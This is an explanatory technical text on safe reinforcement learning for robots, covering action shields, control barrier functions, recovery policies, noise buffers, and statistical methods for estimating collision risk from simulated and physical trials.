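In a gridworld, a designer can build a *shield* by listing the forbidden actions in advance. A program first marks every action that can lead directly into an unsafe cell. If a cell has no unmarked actions left, the program treats that cell as unsafe too and marks the actions that can lead into it. It repeats this until nothing changes. If the agent proposes a marked action at run time, the shield replaces it with an unmarked one, such as the agent's next-best choice.

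On a corridor floor without slips, the shield has to forbid only ten moves, one from each cell beside the hazard. The agent can then take the near path without ever colliding, however randomly it explores. On the slippery floor, this shield doesn't help an agent that already knows the way, because such an agent never chooses to step into the hazard. Slips happen after the shield has approved the action, so the agent still collides in 22.4% of runs. A shield that had to rule out every possible collision would leave no actions, since repeated slips can carry the agent into the hazard from any row.

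The designer therefore has to accept some risk. Suppose the shield forbids any action with a collision risk above 1% over two moves, including that action. It forbids moving into the near row, which has a risk of about 2.4%, but allows moving along the far row, which has a risk of 0.06%. The agent takes the far path and collides in 0.6% of runs. If it slips into the near row, every action has a risk of at least 2.5%, so the shield needs an extra rule, such as picking the least dangerous action, which here is stepping back out.

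A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many possible commands, so a shield has to check each one as it comes. The shield that Thumm and colleagues used does this by always keeping a safe stop in reserve. At every time step, it

1. predicts where the robot could be if it follows the proposed action for one more time step and then brakes to a stop,
2. predicts every place that the obstacles could reach in the same period,
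3. allows the action if the two predictions never overlap, and stores the braking manoeuvre,
4. otherwise carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

If the robot starts at rest, it always has a verified stop available. It stays safe as long as the predictions cover everything that can happen and a stopped robot counts as safe.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* lets the robot approach an obstacle but limits how fast the clearance may shrink. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

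$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -k\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At $h = 0$, it may not fall any further.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, and let $h$ be its clearance $c$. At speed $v$ the clearance shrinks at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le kc$. Let $k$ be 2 per second, and suppose the policy always commands 1 m/s. The filter leaves the command alone until the clearance is 50 cm, then lowers the speed to 0.6 m/s at 30 cm and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. The clearance is 6.8 cm one second after the filter first acts and 0.9 cm after two seconds, but it never reaches zero.

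This calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed continuously and as sharply as necessary. Real controllers hold each command for a short time. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $k = 2$, the robot uses up at most 20% of its remaining clearance per step, but with $k = 12$ the filter would let it travel 1.2 times the clearance in one step. Real robots also have limited braking. At $k = 2$, the robot has to slow down at 2 m/s² when the filter first acts. A robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs the full 50 cm to stop and ends up touching the wall. With $k = 1$, the filter acts from a clearance of 1 m and never requires braking harder than 1 m/s².

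When a robot can both steer and brake, many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter usually picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

Correcting a dangerous action before it is carried out is called *action projection*. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) used it on a wheeled robot in an arena with one round obstacle. The policy controlled only the steering, but the filter that corrected its actions could also change the speed. A weight in the filter's formula favored steering over braking.

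In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) restrict the available actions instead of correcting unsafe ones. Their method transforms the agent's choice so that it respects the constraints locally. The agent has almost its full range of actions when it is far from an obstacle, and a narrower range as it gets closer.

### Recovery policies

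A shield or barrier usually corrects one action at a time, whereas a *recovery policy* takes over for as many steps as the robot needs to get out of danger. Near a pillar, for example, it might brake, back away and then return control. It can take over when a learned estimate of risk crosses a threshold, as in the earlier method Recovery RL, or when the robot reaches a boundary set by the designer.

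SafeExplorer uses a boundary to help robots avoid falls rather than collisions. Daneshmand and colleagues first train a recovery policy to stand upright, then define a safe region from the height and tilt of the robot's body. Inside this region, the main policy learns to run or walk. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery policy acts until the robot is back inside or has fallen. The region starts small and grows during training, so the main policy gradually has to handle more situations itself.

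PPO is an on-policy method, so actions chosen by the recovery policy would distort its updates. SafeExplorer therefore leaves the recovery steps out of the main policy update but still counts their consequences in the return. It also trains the main policy to imitate recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. The table gives average falls during training over ten repetitions:

| Simulated robot | PPO without recovery | SafeExplorer | Reduction, also counting the recovery policy's own training |
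|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 3,899 | 15 | 21 times |
| Ant (four-legged) | 37,600 | 866 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 (four-legged) | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8 times |

The last column matters most to someone who has no recovery policy yet and plans to train only once. On Ant, CPO had 838 falls, about as few as SafeExplorer, but earned less than half the reward.

The recovery policy also has to be reliable. On Ant, 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, and SafeExplorer tolerated these failures mainly because it did not imitate them. On Walker2D, another robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO without a recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

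### A buffer for action noise

The motors carry out a corrected action with some error, like any other action. Suppose the robot's actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to $\bar w = 10$ cm/s. The filter limits the commanded speed to $kc$, but the clearance $c$ can then shrink as fast as $kc + \bar w$. If the error keeps pushing the robot towards the wall, the robot will hit it.

To prevent this, the filter has to satisfy the barrier condition for the worst possible error:

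$$v + \bar w \le kc \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v \le k\Big(c - \frac{\bar w}{k}\Big).$$

The buffer is therefore $\bar w/k$, which is 5 cm for $k = 2$. The filter treats the wall as if it stood 5 cm closer. At a clearance of 3 cm, the permitted speed is negative, so the robot has to back away at 4 cm/s or more. Gentler braking needs a wider buffer, which is 10 cm for $k = 1$. If the sensor can also overestimate the clearance by up to $e$, the buffer becomes $\bar w/k + e$, which is 7 cm for $k = 2$ and $e = 2$ cm.

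The same idea works for more complicated robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that computes every state the robot could reach at the next step under bounded noise, and allows an action only if all these states lie in a set within which the robot can remain safe indefinitely.

Under Gaussian noise, no finite buffer rules out a collision, but the designer can choose a bound and calculate the remaining risk. If the speed error has a standard deviation of 5 cm/s, a bound of 20 cm/s is four standard deviations and gives a 10 cm buffer at $k = 2$. At most 0.16% of 50-step runs then contain an error towards the wall that exceeds the bound, whether or not the errors are independent. For 5,000-step runs, this upper limit rises to 16%.

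The true collision risk may be much lower, because a single large error doesn't necessarily use up the whole buffer. With the 5 cm buffer, steps of 0.1 seconds and a policy that keeps pushing towards the wall, the clearance settles around 5 cm if the speed errors are independent. Its standard deviation is only 0.8 cm, so a collision is extremely unlikely. If the motors have the same error throughout a run, the robot hits the wall whenever that error exceeds 10 cm/s, which happens in about 2.3% of runs. The filter can correct for an error once it shows up in the measured clearance, but the simple barrier doesn't use past errors to predict that the motors will run fast again.

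Daneshmand and colleagues tested how noise affects a recovery policy. They retrained SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise added to every action, including the recovery policy's, and repeated each setting ten times:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average falls during training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 | 1,863 |

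These are falls of a simulated running robot, not collisions with obstacles. The safe region was larger than in the main experiment, which probably explains why there were more than 15 falls even without noise. The difference between noise levels 0 and 0.05 is well within the variation between repetitions. At 0.20 the method failed, and Daneshmand and colleagues note that the noise was then about as large as the recovery policy's own actions. With that much noise, the policy can hardly steady the robot. Since they trained a new policy at each noise level, the test doesn't show what happens when noise first appears after training.

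### Part of the policy or part of the environment

A filter that runs during training changes the data the agent learns from. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to handle this. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm records only the proposed action and the outcome. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, so the algorithm records the corrected action and calculates how changing the proposed action would have changed it.

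Both versions lose information when several proposals lead to the same correction, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. Suppose the filter limits the robot to 0.6 m/s near the wall. Proposals of 0.8 and 1.0 m/s both become 0.6 and receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that 0.8 was closer to a safe action. With the filter in the environment, an accurate value function is flat between these proposals. With the filter in the policy, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the corrected speed, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

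Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether or not the filter is part of the policy. For algorithms such as A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that uses a random policy and learns only the values of states, the training updates are also identical. The choice matters for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. The zero gradient always affects training when the filter is part of the policy, but when it is not, small errors in the learned value function can produce a usable gradient.

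They tested this on four tasks. In the navigation task, a point-shaped robot had to reach a goal among three obstacles, one of which always lay in the way. The table gives the results at a weight of 0.5 for the versions with an added penalty or loss:

| TD3 with the filter in… | Average return | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | −34.2 | 84 |
| the environment, with a penalty for corrections | −32.7 | 80 |
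| the policy | −51.3 | 82 |
| the policy, with a loss for the size of each correction | −26.1 | 44 |
| the policy, with a second network that predicts future penalties | −31.0 | 43 |

The filter worked poorly inside the policy until the algorithm also penalised the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With this penalty, the filter inside the policy did better than the filter in the environment, though returns varied widely between runs. Training took about 3.6 times as long in this task and up to 12 times as long in others, because the algorithm had to differentiate through the correction.

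A2C without any penalty had an average return of −19.5, better than every version of TD3 in the table. A designer can therefore reasonably start by placing the filter in the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The analysis doesn't cover PPO or SAC, whose extra modifications would need separate proofs.

### Reducing interventions

Frequent interventions by the shield can make a robot brake abruptly or swerve, which wears out hardware and disturbs people nearby. Penalizing the agent for each intervention can discourage this, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In a Safety Gym task, Thumm and colleagues found in 2023 that a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of everything else and performed much worse.

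Penalizing the agent for corrections can even make them more frequent. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, A2C needed 57 corrections per run without a penalty and 100 with a penalty weight of 1, while its return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. Their penalty grows with the square of the correction, so even many tiny corrections incur little penalty. The agent may have learned to stay near the edge of the safe set instead of going around the obstacle.

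Thumm and colleagues tried changing risky actions earlier, so that the shield would not have to brake. Their shield checks the robot several times during each of the agent's actions. Before an action starts, a separate check predicts whether the shield would have to intervene during it. If so, *proactive replacement* tries random alternatives until one passes the check, while *proactive projection* looks for a safe position near the one the robot was heading for. If neither finds an action, the robot carries out a neutral one, such as a command of zero, and the shield still protects it.

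In a simulated task where a robot arm worked next to a person, replacement and projection both reduced interventions by a factor of about 10, replacement with no loss of performance and projection with a slight loss. Projection also worked well in Safety Gym, but replacement often failed to find a safe alternative by random sampling. The shielded agents had zero safety cost in the Goal tasks, which Thumm and colleagues presented as the first such guarantee in Safety Gym. The shield received the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent had only lidar.

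### How filters fail

A filter is only as accurate as its obstacle model. If the wall is 10 cm closer than the map shows and the buffer is 5 cm, the robot still hits the wall, but the filter limits its speed to 10 cm/s instead of the 1 m/s that the policy commanded. Guerrier and colleagues avoided most of this problem by assuming known obstacle positions and tracking their robot with motion-capture cameras. Liu and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the distance to complicated shapes such as shelves and moving people, and the designer has to include the network's errors in the buffer. Hidden obstacles are even harder to handle. Designers can make a filter account for something emerging from behind every object, but the filter then has to forbid many more actions.

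Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose the robot is between two walls with 4 cm of clearance on each side, and the filter uses a 5 cm buffer and $k = 2$. The filter then requires the robot to move away from both walls at 2 cm/s or more at the same time, which is impossible. Markgraf and colleagues define their projection only for states where a safe action exists, so an engineer has to add a fallback for the others. The usual fallback is to stop, but stopping isn't always safe. In one Safety Gym task, the correct button changes when the robot touches it, so a robot standing on it is suddenly violating a safety constraint. Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of their shield for this reason.

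A filter can also keep the robot from reaching its goal. If a policy drives straight at a pillar and the filter can only reduce the speed, the robot stops in front of it. Allowing for every possible movement of a person has a similar effect in a crowded room. If people can walk at 1.6 m/s and the robot needs half a second to stop, the filter has to keep 80 cm clear around each person, in addition to the robot's stopping distance. A smaller zone would let the robot move but would not cover every movement a person could make.

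Finally, the policy may come to rely on the filter. In Guerrier and colleagues' simulation, hitting the obstacle carried a 10-point penalty but did not end the run. SAC without a filter never learned to reach the goal. With the filter on during training, it learned to reach the goal from every starting position they tested, but when they switched the filter off, the robot drove through the obstacle. The agent had never collided with the obstacle during training, and its value function assigned high values to positions inside it.

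They avoided this by gradually withdrawing the filter during training. Near the obstacle, the robot carried out a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's, and the filter's weight fell to zero over time. The final policy reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without the filter. Because the policy had to learn about collisions as the protection weakened, this approach is better suited to simulation than to training on a real robot. Penalising the policy for differing from the filter's action, without applying the correction, did not work at all.

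Daneshmand and colleagues instead treat the recovery policy as permanent. At the end of training, it still controlled the Go1 robot on about 5% of steps. When they switched it off, the robot fell 0.39 times per episode on average and its return dropped by about 11%. An engineer who plans to remove a filter after training should first run simulations without it and count the failures.

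## Judging a policy from its trajectories

The number of collisions in simulation can vary greatly with the start positions, the noise or the way the simulator handles contact. In a sound test, the designer fixes these conditions first, then records the runs, plots the paths over the obstacle map, computes several measures, and finally searches for failures that did not occur in the recorded runs.

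### Recording the runs

The start positions should cover the whole area where the robot will work and include a few difficult ones, such as a start directly opposite an obstacle, where a policy may fail to choose which way to go around it. Choosing the starts before seeing any results prevents the designer from dropping inconvenient ones later. If every policy gets the same starts and random seeds, luck accounts for less of the difference between policies.

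Tests should include noise at the level expected in use and at least one higher level. Varying one source of noise at a time shows which one matters. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) separately varied the errors in a simulated robot's lidar, estimated position and motion as it moved among 20 moving obstacles. The policies trained with AutoRL, which searches automatically for reward weights and network sizes, tolerated even a lidar error of 1 m, which badly affected two classical planners.

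The policy has to run exactly as it will in use, with the same filter and the same rule for choosing actions. Switching to the mode policy after training, for example, can push the corridor agent's collision rate over its limit. The log entry for each step should contain the state, the proposed action, the action after any correction, and the clearance. Without the proposed actions, nobody can tell whether the policy or the filter avoided an obstacle.

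Results also depend on how the simulator handles contact. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In the usual setting, an agent that drives into a wall slides along it. When walls blocked the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Sliding also causes errors in programs that infer a collision from a failure to move, because a sliding agent is still moving.

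### Plotting the paths

Most plots show the path of the robot's centre, which can look clear of a pillar while the robot's edge scrapes it. Enlarging every plotted obstacle by the robot's radius corrects this. Plotting every run as a thin line is better than plotting an average path, because if half the runs pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it.

Plots can also reveal behaviour that summary statistics hide. Chiang and colleagues compared AutoRL with a policy whose reward they had tuned by hand. The hand-tuned policy took long routes and had a respectable success rate of 88.3%, compared with 98.7% for AutoRL. Plots of its routes showed the robot twirling as it alternated between driving forwards and backwards, though the length of the routes alone might have suggested caution. The robot's lidar covered only 220 degrees, so it couldn't detect obstacles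 behind it.

### What each measure leaves out

The *collision rate* is the share of runs with at least one collision. Some researchers instead divide the number of collisions by the number of time steps, as in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The two figures can differ greatly. In a simulation from *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), collisions took up only 0.06% of the time steps, but 108 of the 600 runs (18%) ended in one. Neither figure distinguishes a scrape from a crash, and both are zero for a robot that never moves. In the same simulation, near misses took up 3.93% of the time steps, about 65 times the share for collisions, so they provide much more data for comparing policies.

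*Success without collision* counts a run only if the robot reaches the goal and touches nothing on the way. The safe success rate in *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in real time, also excludes runs with hazards or traffic violations. The ordinary success rate can be very misleading, as between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs by Pham and colleagues' agents involved contact. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) placed a new block on the table in front of a trained robot arm. The arm still reached its goal in every run, but it collided in 32% to 100% of them, depending on where the block stood. Success without collision doesn't distinguish a robot that crashed from one that ran out of time, so designers should report safe arrivals, collisions and timeouts separately.

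The *minimum clearance* of a run is the smallest clearance at any of its steps, so even a clean run provides information about risk. Spalter and colleagues added a controller that corrects the arm's path to keep it at least 15 mm from obstacles, and plotted the closest distance in each run. The controller plans several points ahead, and they had to decide how many of these the arm should carry out before planning again:

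| Points carried out | Collisions in 100 runs | Runs reaching the goal | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 84% | 18.3 mm |
| 7 | 0 | 88% | 16.7 mm |
| 8 | 0 | 93% | 15.2 mm |

Spalter and colleagues chose seven points, although eight would be the better choice judged on collisions and success alone. With eight, the arm's closest distance to an obstacle was barely above the buffer, and in a shorter test with nine, the arm collided in 20% of runs.

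The smallest clearance from an obstacle over a whole test depends on a single run and tends to shrink as the test gets longer. A low percentile, such as the clearance that only 5% of runs fall below, is steadier. Neither measure accounts for speed.

*Time to collision* accounts for speed by dividing the clearance by the rate at which it is shrinking. At a clearance of 50 cm, it is half a second for a robot approaching at 1 m/s and five seconds for one approaching at 10 cm/s. However, a robot driving parallel to a wall has an infinite time to collision even at a clearance of 1 cm, where a small sideways error would cause a crash.

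For moving obstacles, captains and pilots use the *closest point of approach*. Let $p$ be the obstacle's position relative to the robot and $v$ its relative velocity. If they are approaching each other and both keep their course and speed, the time until they are closest and their distance at that moment are

$$t^* = -\frac{p\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad d^* = \lVert p + v\,t^*\rVert.$$

If a robot drives east at 1 m/s and a person 4 m further east and 3 m further south walks north at the same speed, the formulas, which assume constant course and speed, predict that their centres will be closest after 3.5 seconds, at 71 cm apart. But if the person stops after three seconds, the robot will be a metre away and heading straight for them. Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023) criticise this assumption in *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* because it ignores such changes. They trained a network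 to predict the obstacles' movements and gave the agent distances and times based on these predictions, which halved collisions in their simulation. A recording already contains the actual closest distance, so the predicted values are mainly useful for finding out how late the agent reacted.

*Path length* shows how much distance a margin adds. Researchers often combine it with success as success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the reference length divided by the length travelled, up to a maximum of 1. Taking a longer path to stay clear of obstacles therefore lowers the score. If the reference is the shortest route, a robot that scrapes the pillar on its way to the goal scores 1, while one that leaves 30 cm of space scores 0.96.

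Path length can also reveal the effects of noise when the success rate hardly changes. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, made an existing agent take its lowest-rated action on each of its first three steps. Its success rate fell from 79.4% to 74.2%, but its SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 70.0% to 47.8%, because the agent often reached the goal after a long detour. The agent moved between fixed viewpoints and couldn't collide, so the test doesn't measure safety.

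The *number of filter interventions* shows how much the policy depends on its filter. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks forward moves likely to hit something. The guard reduced steps with contact by 62% to 98% across five agents when walls stopped the agent. In a preliminary run with one agent, 95% of episodes had at most three interventions based on the depth cameras, and the maximum was nine. The count doesn't distinguish small corrections from large ones. It can also be low because the filter fails to detect dangers, so it is only useful alongside the collision rate.

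### Two policies with the same return

The robot that goes around a pillar needs 42 steps for any route with a clearance below about 13 cm. Suppose one policy passes the pillar at 6 cm and another at 12 cm. Both have a return of −42 and complete 100 test runs without a collision. On each of the four steps closest to the pillar, the robot's position has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Assume these errors don't change the number of steps.

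| | 6 cm policy | 12 cm policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median minimum clearance | 4.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 5th percentile of minimum clearance | 1.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Collision probability | 0.54% | below 0.000001% |
| Median with doubled noise | 2.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 5th percentile with doubled noise | −2.9 cm | 3.1 cm |
| Collision probability with doubled noise | 24% | 0.54% |

The 6 cm policy has a 58% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision, so its clean record is not unusual. When the noise doubles, it collides in almost a quarter of its runs. The 12 cm policy is then as safe as the 6 cm policy was at the original noise level, because doubling the noise has the same effect on risk as halving the clearance.

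A designer could have predicted the danger from the first test. The 6 cm policy keeps 6 cm of clearance without noise, and noise lowers the 5th percentile of clearance by 4.5 cm. Errors twice as large would lower it by 9 cm, to 3 cm inside the pillar, so more than 5% of runs would collide. This extrapolation assumes that the policy corrects large errors as well as small ones, so the designer should still run the test at the higher noise level.

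### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy collides with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the others, it completes $n$ runs without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the collision probability is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 3%. A policy that collides in one run out of 40 would still produce such a record about 8% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a collision, or about 47,000 runs if one of them ends in a collision.

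*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 policies for keeping a simulated humanoid standing. With 36 of the policies, the humanoid never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

When a test does contain collisions, the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" works poorly for small rates. For three collisions in 100 runs, it gives a range from −0.4% to 6.4%. The Wilson interval, which Pham and colleagues use, avoids negative values. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate and $z = 1.96$, it is

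$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

which gives 1.0% to 8.5%.

These bounds apply only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. A hundred runs from a single start give a bound for that start alone. Choosing a policy by its test result also invalidates the bound. If 20 policies each collide in 3% of runs, there is a 62% chance that at least one completes its 100 test runs without a collision. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs.

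### Importance sampling

A designer who can't do 30,000 runs can make dangerous events more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. In *importance sampling*, each run gets a weight equal to its probability under the real conditions divided by its probability in the test. Runs without a collision are then counted as zero, and the average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability.

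On the corridor's far path, a collision takes two slips in a row. If the tester raises the chance of a slip towards the hazard from 2.5% to 25% per move, each slip multiplies the run's weight by $0.025/0.25 = 0.1$, and each move without a slip multiplies it by $0.975/0.75 = 1.3$. A run with three normal moves followed by two slips counts as $1.3^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.022$ collisions. To estimate the collision probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, the tester needs about 470 runs with the raised slip rate, compared with about 15,500 ordinary runs.

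Too many slips make the test less efficient than ordinary testing. If the chance of a slip is 70% per move, the weights vary so much that the estimate needs about six times as many runs. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that when failures happen in several distinct ways, importance sampling may miss the less likely ones and give a biased estimate. For example, a tester who increases only slips will learn little about collisions caused by faulty sensors.

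In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot walking over uneven terrain. A learned model predicted which terrain was risky, and the simulator chose that terrain more often. From about 120,000 weighted runs per policy, they estimated failure rates of 3.6 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.5 in 10,000 for an improved one. An ordinary test with as many runs would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy, so the gain in precision over such a test depends on how evenly the weights were spread.

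Importance-sampling weights multiply at each step, so they can become extreme on long runs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) developed a method that learns which disturbances to favour in each state, described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They report more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods on four systems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies importance sampling to sets of start states, to certify how likely a failure is from a given set.

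### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent to cause a collision using the most likely disturbances it can find. Unlike in adversarial training, the policy under attack no longer changes. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely paths to a mid-air collision.

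*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the testing agent added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The agent's reward at each step was the logarithm of the error's probability density, so unlikely errors lowered its return. If a run ended without a collision, the agent received a penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

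Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under such errors. After 1,000 training runs, the testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. The agent chose errors that would be extremely rare in ordinary driving, so this figure is not the truck's collision rate there. The collisions it caused also followed much the same pattern, a problem known as *mode collapse*, so fixing that one weakness may leave others undiscovered.

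### Learned failure search

A tester can also train a model on earlier runs to predict where failures are likely, then use the remaining runs to test there. Since a good policy rarely fails, Uesato and colleagues trained their model on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. To search for a failure, they drew many random start conditions, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

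For a simulated racing car, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a collision with a wall, and the learned search needed five. For the humanoid, the figures were about 110,000 and 33. These are medians over five policies. The median reduction in runs was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

The same model can guide importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues multiplied the ordinary probability of each start by the square root of its predicted risk, which minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are correct. They needed 750 runs to estimate the car's collision probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 ordinary runs. The approach depends on the final policy failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the sampling will favour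 the wrong starts.

Warner and colleagues also tested a more recent method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, on the truck. It trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on these and repeats. In 300 test runs it found nine collisions, far fewer than adaptive stress testing, but the errors were more varied and much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, which gives engineers near misses to study as well.

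### Why a safe-looking path may not be safe

Almost any policy can look safe if someone selects the right runs. On the corridor's near path, about 78 of every 100 runs are clean, so a figure could easily show only clean ones. Ten runs chosen at random would all be clean only 8% of the time. If there are too many runs to plot, the designer can set a rule in advance, such as showing the first 20 runs and the five with the smallest clearance. A path drawn without noise is even less informative than selected runs, because the near path then appears as a straight line that never touches the hazard.

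Crashes can make a policy look efficient by cutting runs short, as they did in the corridor and in the Safety Gym tests by Nangue Tasse and colleagues. Average path lengths should therefore include only runs that reached the goal.

A wide path doesn't prove that the policy is cautious. If a robot passes a pillar at 40 cm, the straight line to the goal may simply happen to run there. The designer can find out by moving the pillar onto that line:

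| What the robot does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Goes around the pillar with plenty of clearance | The policy keeps a margin |
| Turns late and almost touches the pillar | The policy detects the pillar but keeps little margin |
| Drives into the pillar | The policy has memorised a route or can't detect the pillar |

Testing one new position isn't enough, because the detour could be wide by chance there too. If the clearance stays similar across several positions, it is probably the policy's real margin. Enlarging the obstacle tests how much error that margin allows for. With Hao's robot arm, two sets of policies looked equally safe until the pillars were enlarged.

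Varying the noise helps identify the cause of a collision. If the robot still collides from the same start without noise, the cause is systematic, such as a blind spot or an error in the map. If collisions appear only as the noise increases, the margin is too thin or the policy corrects its course too slowly.

Replaying each start many times shows whether a few starts account for most of the risk. Suppose a policy runs 50 times from each of 20 starts and collides in 50 of the 1,000 runs. If the risk is even, each start has about two or three collisions. If four starts have about 11 each and the others almost none, the robot is taking a dangerous shortcut from those four. The paths from a single start can also split into two groups, as when a corridor agent chooses at random between the near and far paths.

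### From simulation to a physical robot

In 2018, Chiang and colleagues tested their AutoRL policies on a physical robot. The robot completed three runs without a collision, covering about 240 m in total. It also got through a corridor only 30 cm wider than itself on all four attempts. These results were encouraging evidence that the policies could transfer to a real building, but there were too few trials to learn much about rare collisions. With four successes in four attempts, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 53%. If collisions are equally likely anywhere along the route, the corresponding bound from 240 m without a collision is one every 80 m.

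The physical paths were close to the simulated ones but included more turning, which Chiang and colleagues attributed to the delay between sensing and acting. The policy chose an action five times a second and could drive at up to 1 m/s. At full speed, the robot would travel 20 cm during a one-step delay, and the corridor left only 15 cm of clearance on each side.

In a separate test around a person playing with a dog, the only failures involved obstacles that the lidar could not detect, such as feet below its field of view. The policy had tolerated very large random lidar errors in simulation, but random errors don't reproduce a permanent blind spot or the errors that worn tyres and poor lighting can cause throughout a run.

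Tests on physical robots are still small. In 2026, He and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They used importance sampling to choose difficult starting positions for 50 trials, and estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, and intervals based on so little data may be too narrow. A failure here meant not completing the task, so these rates don't measure collisions.

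With so few physical runs, clearance is more informative than the number of collisions. Twenty runs without a collision still leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on the collision probability. But if the minimum clearance in four of them is below the simulated 5th percentile, the simulator is probably too optimistic, because this would happen less than 2% of the time if the simulator were accurate. Engineers can make the comparison with virtual obstacles, as in the quadrotor flights around virtual cylinders, so that a robot with too small a margin doesn't hit anything.
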